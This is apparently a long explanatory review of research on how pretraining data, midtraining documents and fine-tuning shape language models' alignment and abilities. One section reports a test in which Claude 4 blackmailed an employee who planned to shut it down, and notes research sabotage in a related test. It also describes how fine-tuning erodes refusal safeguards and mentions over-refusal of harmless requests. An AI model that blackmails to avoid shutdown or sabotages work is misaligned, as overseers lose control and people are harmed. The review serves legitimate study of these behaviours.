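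Adding the aligned documents only in midtraining took about a tenth as much synthetic text as adding them throughout. With the helpful-assistant prompt, it lowered the score from 34% to 14%, about four-fifths of the improvement from the longer approach. Without a system prompt, it achieved only half the improvement, with a score of 24%. A short extra stage after midtraining worked better, with scores of 9% with the prompt and 15% without it. That stage used a billion tokens, half of them about aligned AIs and half repeated from earlier training. Developers can add such a stage to an existing base model without repeating its pretraining.

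### What the scores leave open

A model could choose the honest answer to a multiple-choice question and still cheat on a long task where it has tools and something to gain. The models were too small to be tested on such tasks. The multiple-choice test also partly measures whether a model can identify the answer its developers would want. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, chose the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time with the helpful-assistant prompt, and 99% of the time when the prompt told it to answer as a misaligned AI would.

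The held-out questions are a limited check, because the same model wrote them in the same format about the same sort of dilemma. In a separate trial, Tice and colleagues used fiction that resembled the test much less. They added kind AIs to out-of-copyright novels, such as a loyal AI companion for Huckleberry Finn. About 880 million tokens of these stories worked far less well than the documents written around the test's scenarios. The researchers think the similarity between documents and test may account for much of the main result, although the novels may also have worked less well because most of their text is about things other than the AI. The added documents made little difference on tests of broad personality traits such as extraversion.

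Post-training might also have closed most of the gap if its safety examples had better matched the questions. The examples mostly taught the model to refuse requests for dangerous or offensive material, while the questions were about deception and seizing power. The standard 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, which had over ten times as much pretraining and fuller post-training, scored 13% with the helpful-assistant prompt. The older Olmo 2 model of the same size scored 8%. Ordinary training can therefore produce scores similar to those of the model trained with the added documents.

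Adding text about aligned AIs throughout training slightly lowered the average score on seven standard tests, from 49% to 45%. Scores fell by 11 points each on school science and everyday physical reasoning. The version with this text only in midtraining averaged 47%. The researchers ran each condition once, so they can't tell whether the added text caused these drops or normal variation between runs did.

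### Do models drift back?

Even if post-training covers up a habit from pretraining, the habit might return when a customer fine-tunes the model on something else. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that models tend to revert in this way, which they call elasticity.

Their argument starts from the amount of data. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data, and D₃ a still smaller set used for later fine-tuning. As D₃ grows, the model fits both earlier sets less well. Ji and colleagues derive that, up to a constant factor,

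(loss of fit to D₂) ≈ (|D₁| / |D₂|) × (loss of fit to D₁)

where |D| is the size of a dataset. They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one, and a large dataset is like a stiff spring. For Olmo 3's smaller Instruct model, the ratio of pretraining to fine-tuning tokens is about 1,700. Taken literally, further fine-tuning would damage what the model learned in fine-tuning about 1,700 times as fast as what it learned in pretraining.

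The derivation treats the model as an ideal compressor of the three datasets combined and relies on an assumption about how probability is distributed in each dataset. It has no term for the order in which the model saw the data.

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers or positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more of the good examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster once the bad examples started. The fall then slowed, which the researchers interpret as the model getting close to its pretrained behaviour. The initial fall was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. In another experiment, the researchers saved copies of a model at different points in fine-tuning and trained each copy on answers written by another. Training a later copy on an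 earlier one's answers always gave a lower loss than the reverse, though sometimes only slightly (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case).

These experiments show that a small amount of opposing data can quickly undo fine-tuning. They are weaker evidence that models tend to revert to their pretrained behaviour, because the bad examples themselves trained the model in that direction. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies the theory to individual examples, and argues that those most likely to cause reversion are the ones whose target answers differ most from what the aligned model would predict.

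Fine-tuning on something unrelated is a better test of whether models drift back toward their base models' behavior. Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on another 730 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions, and the rates of misaligned choices stayed close to their post-training levels. However, post-training had only lowered the unfiltered model's rate from 45% to about 34%, so any drift back would have been small and hard to see.

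### The last text before fine-tuning

In Tice and colleagues' base models, documents added late in training had more effect than documents added throughout. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, studied timing more directly. They made six copies of a 1-billion-weight model partway through training, after 49 billion tokens, and trained each copy on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text: ordinary web pages, web pages chosen by another filter, mathematics, synthetic educational text, discussion of how AI should behave, or safety text. The safety text consisted of harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts.

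All six copies then had the same fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests. At that point they were almost indistinguishable, scoring within about a point of one another on refusals, following instructions and general ability. The researchers next gave them preference training aimed at helpfulness, which tends to weaken refusals as a side effect. They measured

erosion = refusal rate before preference training − refusal rate after it

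Across three tests of harmful requests, the web-text copy lost 32.2 percentage points and the safety-text copy lost 24.0. Reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task had a similar effect. The web-text copy lost 16.9 points and the safety-text copy lost 6.1, although both learned the arithmetic equally well. The text about how AI should behave contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but gave no consistent protection, so the safety text is unlikely to have worked by teaching the model to repeat refusal phrases.

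The order of training also mattered. The researchers trained two more copies on the same safety text and web text, in opposite orders. With the safety text last, the copy lost 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points on the three tests. With the safety text first, it lost 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7. A theory based only on the amounts of data, such as Ji and colleagues' spring formula, doesn't predict this difference.

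The effect may be too small to matter in a large model unless the developer adds a lot of text. Lu and colleagues found that safety text equal to 1% of the preceding training reduced erosion by about 9 points. At 0.1% the reduction was 3 points, less than the variation between runs, and at about 0.01% it was close to zero. For Olmo 3, 1% of pretraining would be 59 billion tokens. Tice and colleagues got a large effect from a late addition of about 0.1%, but they measured choices on questions closely related to the documents, whereas Lu and colleagues measured how well a separately learned habit survived.

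The protected habit was not entirely desirable. The safety-text copy also refused harmless requests more often, and a separate classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. The finding still complicates how developers compare models, because two models can pass the same tests after fine-tuning and then respond quite differently to the next round of training.

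### Knowledge that was never there

Removing text about AI changed behaviour only moderately. Filtering can work better at keeping a model from learning specific facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents on a hazardous area of biology before pretraining. The resulting models did much worse than an unfiltered model on questions about that area, and about as well on unrelated subjects. Tice and colleagues used the same unfiltered model as their baseline.

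The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. Filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 training steps on some 300 million tokens of relevant text, while safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Those safeguards train the model not to use knowledge that is still in its weights, so a little further training can bring it out again. A filtered model has to learn the material almost from the beginning. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly weakened the other safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge.

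A much larger set of documents might eventually overcome this resistance and teach the missing facts, just as the repair records taught talkie-1930 to program. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage with the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it well, because they had kept their general ability to read.

Unlike a body of facts, a new habit is something a model can learn from a short description or a few examples, using concepts it already has. This may be why adding good examples changed Tice and colleagues' models more than filtering did. For facts, however, O'Brien and colleagues found that training on deliberately false documents about the hazardous subject had no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

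### Use in commercial models

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has trained every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 on such documents. Some discuss Claude's constitution, a written account of the character and values the company wants the model to have, and others are stories about AIs that behave accordingly.

Anthropic's tests measure behaviour more directly than multiple-choice questions do. In one, the model handles email at a fictional organisation and learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Training an experimental model on a large set of constitution documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories were about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4 had blackmailed people because its safety training was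 almost entirely chat, so in an unfamiliar setting with email and other tools it fell back on what its pretraining text suggested an AI in a dramatic story would do. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a different name. This fits the persona selection model, the idea that post-training selects one of the many characters a model has learned to simulate.

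Fiction worked here, although it had largely failed for Tice and colleagues. The difference may be due to Anthropic's much larger models, or to its stories, which narrate the AI's reasons as well as its actions, but Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories matter. Fine-tuning on conversations in which Claude gave users thoughtful advice on ethical problems was also effective. Only 3 million tokens of them brought the average misalignment rate on three such tests close to zero. Anthropic changed several parts of its training at once, so the improvement in its released models can't be credited to the documents alone.

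Documents about AI may work partly by changing how a model interprets later training examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) midtrained models on different descriptions of how they should behave, then gave them identical fine-tuning, and the models ended up with different values. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, reproduced this kind of effect and tested its limits, using models of up to 110 billion weights. Their models assigned crews to trading ships in an invented world. Some had trained on 190 million tokens about AIs that follow a charter of fair rules, and others on the same amount about AIs that choose the cheapest crew. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same 8,192 examples, in which both principles led to the same choice. When the principles later conflicted, the first group followed the charter 90% of the time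 and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

The researchers next replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite principle. The rate at which the first group followed the charter fell from 90% to 13%, and the rate at which the second group chose the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%. The second change is hard to explain as a return to pretraining, because the charter was invented for the experiment. A few clear examples had more effect than a large number of documents. Yet when asked about the charter, the models in the first group still described and endorsed it as before. A questionnaire would not have detected the change, which is a reason for caution about Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice scores.

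Their models kept the effect of the added documents through post-training, but that training had little to do with the behaviour being studied and probably contained few examples that contradicted it. The evidence on reinforcement learning is also mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that the documents' benefit lasted when the reinforcement learning itself rewarded harmless behaviour. Baines and colleagues used rewards that didn't distinguish between the two principles. When the model answered without writing out its reasoning, the charter documents raised rule-following by only 8 points, compared with 34 after ordinary fine-tuning. They also cite a March 2026 report from OpenAI, by Korbak and colleagues, in which the effects of such documents mostly disappeared when the developer trained the model to reason.

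## How little data it takes to adapt a pretrained model

In the trading-ship experiment, 164 fine-tuning examples had more effect than 190 million tokens of earlier documents. One explanation for results like this is that a pretrained model already contains most of what a new behaviour requires, so a few examples can bring it out. In *LIMA*, the best-known case for this idea, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned a base model into a chatbot with only 1,000 examples.

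### A chatbot from 1,000 examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA, a model with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 examples totaling about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 questions with highly rated answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit and 50 examples from an existing set of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves. The questions covered many subjects, but the answers all had to sound like the same helpful assistant, so the researchers dropped forum answers that used the first person or referred to other replies. They used no preference training or reinforcement learning.

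The researchers then gave 300 new prompts to the resulting model, LIMA, and to five others, and asked crowd workers to compare the answers in pairs. The workers rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than that of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 43% of cases, and preferred GPT-4's in the rest. They rated LIMA's answer as good or better in 58% of comparisons with Google's Bard and 65% of those with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA also did better than a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. The commercial models were the versions available in April 2023.

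Fine-tuning a smaller model on more data of the same kind, up to 16 times as many forum answers, didn't improve ChatGPT's ratings of its helpfulness. But a few examples of a new kind helped LIMA a lot. Its 1,000 original examples were all single questions with single answers, and it often failed to follow longer conversations. Adding 30 example conversations raised the share of excellent replies in ten test chats from 45.2% to 76.1% and cut failures from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46.

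Zhou and colleagues chose the 1,000 examples to test their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". On this view, later training mainly teaches the model which of the formats in its pretraining text to use when responding to users. "Alignment" here means any training that turns a base model into an assistant, not only training for safety.

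Zhou and colleagues concluded that LIMA's performance strongly supported the hypothesis, but their evidence was narrower than the claim. People who choose between two chatbot answers respond strongly to tone and layout, which are the things fine-tuning should change if the hypothesis is right. Nobody had precisely defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "format", so supporters and critics could cite different kinds of evidence without contradicting one another.

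### Measuring adaptation in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these terms with a length in bits. They define a task T as a supply of inputs and a rule for scoring the outputs. In school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and an output scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score of a computer program P is its average over the inputs:

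score_T(P) = E[S(x, P(x))]

Here x is an input, P(x) is the program's output and S is the scoring rule. The complexity of the task at performance level d is the length of the shortest program that reaches that level:

C(T_d) = min { length(P) : score_T(P) ≥ d }

The program has to contain everything it needs. One that solves 90% of word problems must interpret English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, so it is presumably very long. A second quantity, the conditional complexity, lets the program use a model's weights θ without counting them:

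C(T_d | θ) = min { length(P) : score_T(P, given θ) ≥ d }

If the weights are useful for the task, the program can be much shorter. The saving is the information that the model contains about the task at that level:

I(T_d; θ) = C(T_d) − C(T_d | θ)

In these terms, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks are complex on their own, but a short program with access to a pretrained model can do them well. This version includes no claim about style.

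The definition extends Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. No algorithm can compute either quantity in general, because there is no way to rule out every shorter program. Researchers can only find upper bounds, by writing programs that work and reporting their lengths.

### Three kinds of short program

A program can contain a compressed set of training examples, unpack them, fine-tune the model on them and then answer the test questions. The compression relies on the model's own predictions, using few bits for tokens to which the model assigns high probability and many for tokens to which it assigns low probability. The compressed length is approximately the model's total next-token loss on the text, converted to bits. The largest set in the study, with 395,000 worked mathematics problems, compresses to about 30 million bits, or 4 megabytes.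 That is an average of 76 bits per problem, about the size of a nine- or ten-letter word in an ordinary text file.

Another kind of program contains a small weight update, such as a LoRA file, and adds it to the frozen model. At 16 bits per number, the 16.8 million numbers in the rank-16 update to the smaller Olmo 3 described earlier would take about 34 megabytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also used a LoRA variant that reduces the rank and numerical precision where possible.

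The program can also include a prompt that contains a few worked examples and sometimes a description of the task. The model compresses the prompt in the same way, and its weights don't change. A deployer's system prompt is a program of this kind.

The researchers tried all three on SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, and on both sizes of Olmo 3. They took each model from the end of its main pretraining stage, before midtraining added instructions with answers. The tasks were school mathematics, English-to-French translation, and following instructions with checkable rules such as "do not use commas".

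Very short programs greatly improved the models' scores. Without one, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A 545-byte program raised the larger Olmo 3 to 72.2%, and a 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%. In translation, a 499-byte program raised the smaller Olmo 3's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4. In instruction following, every model reached its best score with a program of little more than 1.25 megabytes. By comparison, Olmo 3's pretraining text came to roughly 24 terabytes.

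The 545-byte result is the best evidence for the hypothesis. Most of those bytes are the Python script that runs the model, and going by the script lengths in the paper, fewer than 200 can have been examples or instructions. That is too little text for a model to learn arithmetic from, but enough for a model that already does arithmetic to pick up what kind of answer to give.

### Olmo 3 7B on school mathematics

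Plotting the best score at each program length shows how much adaptation a model needs. For the smaller Olmo 3 on school mathematics, the best short programs used prompts and scored modestly higher than the unadapted model. The best longer programs used compressed training data, and the best of the longest used weight updates. The score was still far below its maximum at 100,000 bits (12.5 kilobytes), and it levelled off at 67.6% at about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes).

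The researchers also ran the procedure on an untrained model of the same design, with random weights. The best score was 1.1%, even though the longer programs could use all 395,000 problems, so pretraining was essential. Talkie-1930 could likewise already read English before it learned to program from 100,000 repair records.

After post-training, the curve was almost flat. Programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) improved the score little more, so the length needed to approach the model's best score had fallen about 500-fold. Post-training had put into the weights most of the information that a program previously had to supply. It used billions of tokens, including training problems from the same mathematics set. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap could explain part of the drop. They drew the same curves for translation and for a test of logical inference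 to separate the effect of the overlap from that of post-training in general.

SmolLM3 needed much more information to reach its best mathematics score of 58.4%: 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes, which is roughly the size of a complete new copy of its weights. That figure is probably far too high, because the fine-tuning that produced those weights used the mathematics set, which compresses to 4 megabytes. A program could contain the problems and repeat the training instead of storing the new weights. The shorter program didn't match the longer one's score, possibly because the researchers used different training settings when they tested the two kinds of program.

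### What the lengths leave out

The study sets no threshold for "short" or "high performance" because the researchers found no principled way to choose one. They report whole curves instead. This is reasonable, but two readers can accept the same curve and still disagree about whether the adaptation was superficial.

They also left software libraries out of the count, since any practical program would use them. In theory, choosing a different machine, here Python with all its libraries, changes every length by at most a fixed amount. This amount hardly matters for a program of several megabytes, but it could easily be larger than a program of 545 bytes.

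Nobody has measured the complexity of these tasks without a model, which would require finding the shortest program that solves word problems from scratch. The only general upper bound is the length of the adapted program plus the model's compressed weights. The information a model contains about a task is the difference between the task's complexity without the model and with it, so it is unknown too.

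For an organisation that wants to adapt a model, the most important omission is the resources needed to find the program. The researchers counted the length of a finished LoRA file but not the examples used to train it, and they trained their LoRA files on the full datasets. A file's size is therefore a poor guide to how many examples somebody had to collect.

All three tasks also rely on things that pretraining text covers well. A private fact isn't in the weights, so the program has to supply it. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) describes learning new knowledge from small collections of text after pretraining as highly inefficient.

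### Scores that keep rising

If pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's abilities, a few examples should take it close to its best score. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that this is often false. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on between 100 and 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy kept rising, roughly as

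P ∝ D^(1/b)

where P is the accuracy, D the number of examples and b a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 4, each doubling of the examples would multiply the accuracy by about 1.19. The gains get smaller relative to the number of examples but never stop, although the formula must fail eventually because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

The researchers also had a model sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. After 100 examples, formatting errors had mostly disappeared, but reasoning and arithmetic errors continued to fall as the training set grew. The hypothesis therefore describes the first 100 examples fairly well, but not the next several thousand.

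Raghavendra and colleagues' most damaging result concerns how LIMA's success was measured. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. On school mathematics, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy got 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's answer in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics copy's in 0.24%. It favoured a pleasant chatbot style even when the answer was wrong. A similar preference for style may partly explain LIMA's high ratings from human judges.

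Nathan Lambert, who worked on the Olmo models, accepts much of the case for pretraining but rejects the hypothesis. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) also takes the hypothesis to mean that performance should level off quickly. In a post on his blog Interconnects, *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he compares a base model to a Formula 1 car's chassis and engine, and post-training to the aerodynamic changes a team makes to improve the car throughout the season. He thinks post-training extracts and amplifies useful behaviour already in the base model, but that this can take a lot of work and greatly improve performance. His team raised one model's average score from 35 to 48 without repeating most of its pretraining.

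Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that their definition includes the performance level d for this reason. A short program may be enough to score 70% in mathematics, while scoring 95% may require a very long one. Even with their longest programs, they could not substantially improve on the larger Olmo 3's score of 78.4%, and they suggest that the remaining gains may require much more information.

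The reply is valid, since an extra thousand examples can improve a model while adding only a few kilobytes of compressed text. Steadily rising scores are therefore compatible with small amounts of information. But the reply supports only a weaker claim than the original one, because four megabytes of worked mathematics, though tiny beside a pretraining corpus, is much more than a choice of format.

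Chen and colleagues raised another objection in a 2025 paper. They defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model can do after retraining only its output layer, the final step that turns internal values into token probabilities. By that standard, mathematical reasoning isn't superficial, because retraining that layer alone gave poor results. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that the method produces programs that are neither short nor accurate, and they see no reason to look for existing knowledge only in the output layer. Layer-by-layer experiments by Zhao and colleagues support this last point, since applying LoRA to only the first fifth or only the last fifth of a model's layers worked worse than applying it to the middle.

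### Post-training and human behaviour

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason to doubt that post-training changes only the format. The researchers collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 people, containing nearly 26 million responses. In one experiment, people pressed one key if a string was an English word, such as "seaplane", and another if it was not, such as "bunkpunk". The researchers gave models the transcripts and measured the probability the models assigned to the key each person pressed.

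Base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. Statisticians usually call even 0.2 a small effect, but the gap has grown. For instruction-following models, it rose from 0.02 in the Qwen2 generation to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, although the base models got better at predicting people.

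A change of format can't easily explain this, because the transcript fixes the form of the response and the model only has to predict a key. Post-training also tends to make answers more predictable, which could make models miss the variety in human behaviour, but that alone shouldn't change how often their most likely response matches people's choices. Binz and colleagues found that it matched less often after post-training. The gap was largest in reasoning and language experiments. They suggest that base models reproduce common human errors, which training for correct answers then removes.

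The result shows that post-training affects more than tone, but not that the model has gained or lost an ability. A helpful assistant is not a typical person, so a model trained to answer like an assistant may predict typical people less well by default while still containing the information needed to predict them. Changing the format of the prompt did not remove the gap, and describing each participant's age, nationality and other details made almost no difference. Nobody has tested how long a program would need to be to restore the base model's predictions. Fine-tuning can also improve predictions of people. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier part of the same collection, did 0.28 standard deviations better than its base model at predicting people on tasks absent from its training.

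### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

In *LIMA* and most of the work that followed, fine-tuning examples came with answers, but in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers and software checks them. Lambert notes in a blog post that training on a few thousand problems this way can beat fine-tuning on millions of worked solutions. He takes this as strong support for his view that the ability was already in the base model. However, the model learns from many attempts at each problem, so the number of problems understates the amount of training.

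To test whether the ability was there all along, researchers give the base model many attempts too. The measure pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each try,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A problem that the model solves 2% of the time therefore has a pass@1 of 2% but a pass@256 of over 99%. Suppose a test has one problem that the base model solves 10% of the time and another it solves 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises the first to 80% and lowers the second to 0.01%. The average pass@1 rises from 6% to 40%, but the average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to about 51%, because the model now almost never solves the second problem.

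Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. This held in mathematics, coding and problems with images. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a separate run, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

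With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 school problems it rarely got right. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. In a check of only two problems, the base model also assigned fairly high probability to solutions written by the trained model. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had made the model more reliable without teaching it new ways to reason. Fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, raised scores at every number of attempts, which suggests that worked solutions can teach a model methods it would not have found by itself.

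*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes the conclusion about reinforcement learning. Once a model can already solve a problem, further training on it makes the model's answers less varied and adds almost nothing to pass@256. The average can therefore fall even if the model has learned to solve some new problems. The researchers tracked a fixed set of problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, and the model began to solve some of them during training.

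Part of that gain could appear without any learning. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and then a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. Their second experiment avoids this. When they trained only on the problems with the lowest success rate, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

Longer training may also matter. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites ProRL, a 2025 project in which a model trained with prolonged reinforcement learning solved some problems that the base model had missed despite extensive sampling. If a model never solves a problem, ordinary reinforcement learning has no success to reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum to overcome this.

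The most recent result favours the other side but comes from a very small test. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its answer "decisive" after testing a model with 14 billion weights on 30 problems. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 2.1 points, but the base model solved more problems than the reinforcement-trained one when each had 64 attempts. One problem is worth 3.3 points on a test of that size, so the experiment can't settle much.

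According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the findings depend on the base model, the task and the length of training. Even ProRL found continued gains on some tasks and none on others. Much of the disagreement is also about how often a model must succeed before it counts as having an ability. Yue and colleagues point out that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, so any limit on the number of attempts is a practical choice. A customer usually asks a question once, so a model that goes from solving a problem 2% of the time to 80% has become useful to them, whether or not it already had the ability.

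## An organisation's own data: added during pretraining or kept for fine-tuning

The public web contains very little of the kind of text found in a bank's research notes or a manufacturer's service records. An organisation that wants a model to learn from such text can include it in the pretraining data or fine-tune an existing model on it. Fine-tuning looks far cheaper because somebody else has already paid for the pretraining.

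### BloombergGPT

In 2023 Bloomberg, the financial data and news company, chose the expensive option of training a model from scratch. The model, BloombergGPT, has 50 billion weights and was trained on roughly 700 billion tokens. Financial documents from the company's own collection made up 363 billion of those tokens, a little over half, and the rest was general text. Bloomberg argued that one model trained on financial data from the start would do better than a collection of models fine-tuned for separate tasks.

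Later in 2023, researchers at Queen's University in Canada and J.P. Morgan tried OpenAI's GPT-4, a general-purpose model, on several of the same finance tests. GPT-4 did better than BloombergGPT on most of them, including judging the tone of financial news and answering questions about company reports. BloombergGPT was still better at picking out names in financial documents.

The financial text may still have helped. GPT-4 was trained with far more computing power, and Bloomberg didn't publish a version of its model trained only on general text, so nobody can say how much worse BloombergGPT would have been without the company's documents. The episode is better evidence of the commercial risk that a general model could overtake an expensive specialised one within months.

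### The same data at two different times

DatologyAI's *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports the kind of controlled comparison that BloombergGPT lacked. The researchers pretrained models with 1 billion weights on 200 billion tokens, mostly from a general web corpus. Three public datasets, covering music, chemistry and mathematical proofs, stood in for an organisation's private text. Much of the music dataset was tunes written out in letters and numbers. Each dataset had about 300 million tokens, as much text as some 2,000 novels.

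In the usual approach, the researchers pretrained the model on only the general corpus, then fine-tuned it on one of the specialist sets. In the other approach, which they call specialised pretraining, they also drew between 0.1% and 5% of the pretraining tokens from the specialist set, then fine-tuned the model in the same way. The total amount of pretraining stayed the same, so the specialist text replaced some of the general text.

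Because the sets are so small, even a small share involves a lot of repetition. The number of passes over the set is

E = T × δ / |D|

where T is the number of pretraining tokens, δ the specialist share and |D| the size of the specialist set. At a share of 5%, E is 200 billion × 0.05 / 300 million, or about 33 passes. At 2% it is 13, and at 0.1% the model doesn't get through the set once.

The researchers gave fine-tuning alone a fair chance. They tried several learning rates and let training on the specialist set continue for as long as the loss on held-out specialist text kept falling. They then took the lowest loss from each route and calculated

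gain = 100 × (L_usual − L_specialised) / L_usual

| Specialist text | Reduction in loss | Pretraining tokens needed to match the usual route at 200 billion | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-weight model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 114 billion (1.75 times fewer) | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 128 billion (1.56 times fewer) | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 143 billion (1.40 times fewer) | 23% |

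Loss falls very slowly late in pretraining, so an ordinary model would need a great deal more text to achieve the same 2% reduction. This is why the token savings look so much larger than the reduction in loss. At 200 billion tokens, specialised pretraining also raised accuracy by up to 6 points on multiple-choice mathematics and up to 4 points on music theory.

The last column compares the smaller, specialised model with a model of 3 billion weights that the researchers pretrained on general text and fine-tuned in the usual way. A figure of 100% would mean that the smaller model had caught up, but the size of the gap varied by subject. Dividing each reduction in loss by the share of the gap closed puts the larger model's original lead at roughly 1.1% of the loss on proofs, 2.5% on music and 3.5% on chemistry. The smaller model therefore overtook the larger one on proofs, where tripling the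 size had helped least, and closed less than a quarter of the gap on chemistry, where the extra size had helped most.

### Why the surrounding text helps

In fine-tuning, the model trains only on specialist text, and a model with a billion weights can soon begin to memorise 300 million tokens. Its loss on the training text keeps falling, while its loss on unseen text of the same kind starts to rise. In this case, such overfitting began after about five passes.

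Pretraining mixes the same text with much more text of other kinds. Each training step covered about 4.2 million tokens, so at a 5% share only 210,000 of them were specialist. A weight change that helps the model reproduce one particular tune doesn't improve its predictions on the other 95% of the text and may well make them worse, in which case later steps will tend to reverse it. Changes that capture something general about how tunes work are more likely to last. The music model that had already seen its tunes 33 times in pretraining overfitted less in fine-tuning than a model seeing them for the first time.

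Mixing specialist data into pretraining also reduced catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during later training. If a model first sees music notation in fine-tuning, its weights need large changes, which damage its other knowledge. Seeing the notation during pretraining makes those changes smaller. Before fine-tuning, models pretrained with and without specialist data predicted general web text about equally well, provided the specialist share was no more than 5%. After fine-tuning, those pretrained with specialist data did better on both general and specialist text.

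Replay, which mixes some general text back in during fine-tuning, is a remedy for forgetting that takes less compute. The researchers tried it with 10% and 20% general text. Replay slowed the overfitting, but a model with 10% replay still did worse on music than a specialised model without replay. They cannot firmly explain why general text helps so much more when it is mixed with the specialist text from the beginning.

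### When specialised pretraining doesn't help

The gain depends on how much of the subject the general corpus already covers. In a separate experiment with very small models, the researchers pretrained on English and Japanese web text and treated English-to-Japanese translation as the specialist subject. Adding translations early reduced the loss by about 2% when 10% of the general corpus was Japanese, and by about 5% when only 0.1% was. Standard measures of how much two collections of text differ did not correctly rank the three main subjects by gain. One of them put the music set closest to web text, although music gained the most. Only the loss of an ordinary model after fine-tuning on each subject gave the right order, and a customer would have to train such a model to measure it.

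The size of the specialist set matters at least as much. With 3 million or 30 million tokens of music instead of 300 million, the benefit shrank as pretraining went on and could turn into a loss. Even a 0.1% share of 200 billion tokens means 67 passes over the smallest set. For the 30-million-token set, adding music only for the last 20 billion of the 200 billion tokens, at a 1% share, worked better than mixing it in from the start. That schedule made about seven passes over the music. With the 3-million-token set, the model still overfitted badly on the same schedule.

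Longer pretraining also calls for a smaller share. On the full music set, a share of 10% gave the lowest loss up to about 30 billion tokens, then began to do harm. Past 240 billion tokens, a share of 2% was best. The researchers fitted this pattern with a formula of roughly the form

test loss = A·T^(−a) + C + B·T^b

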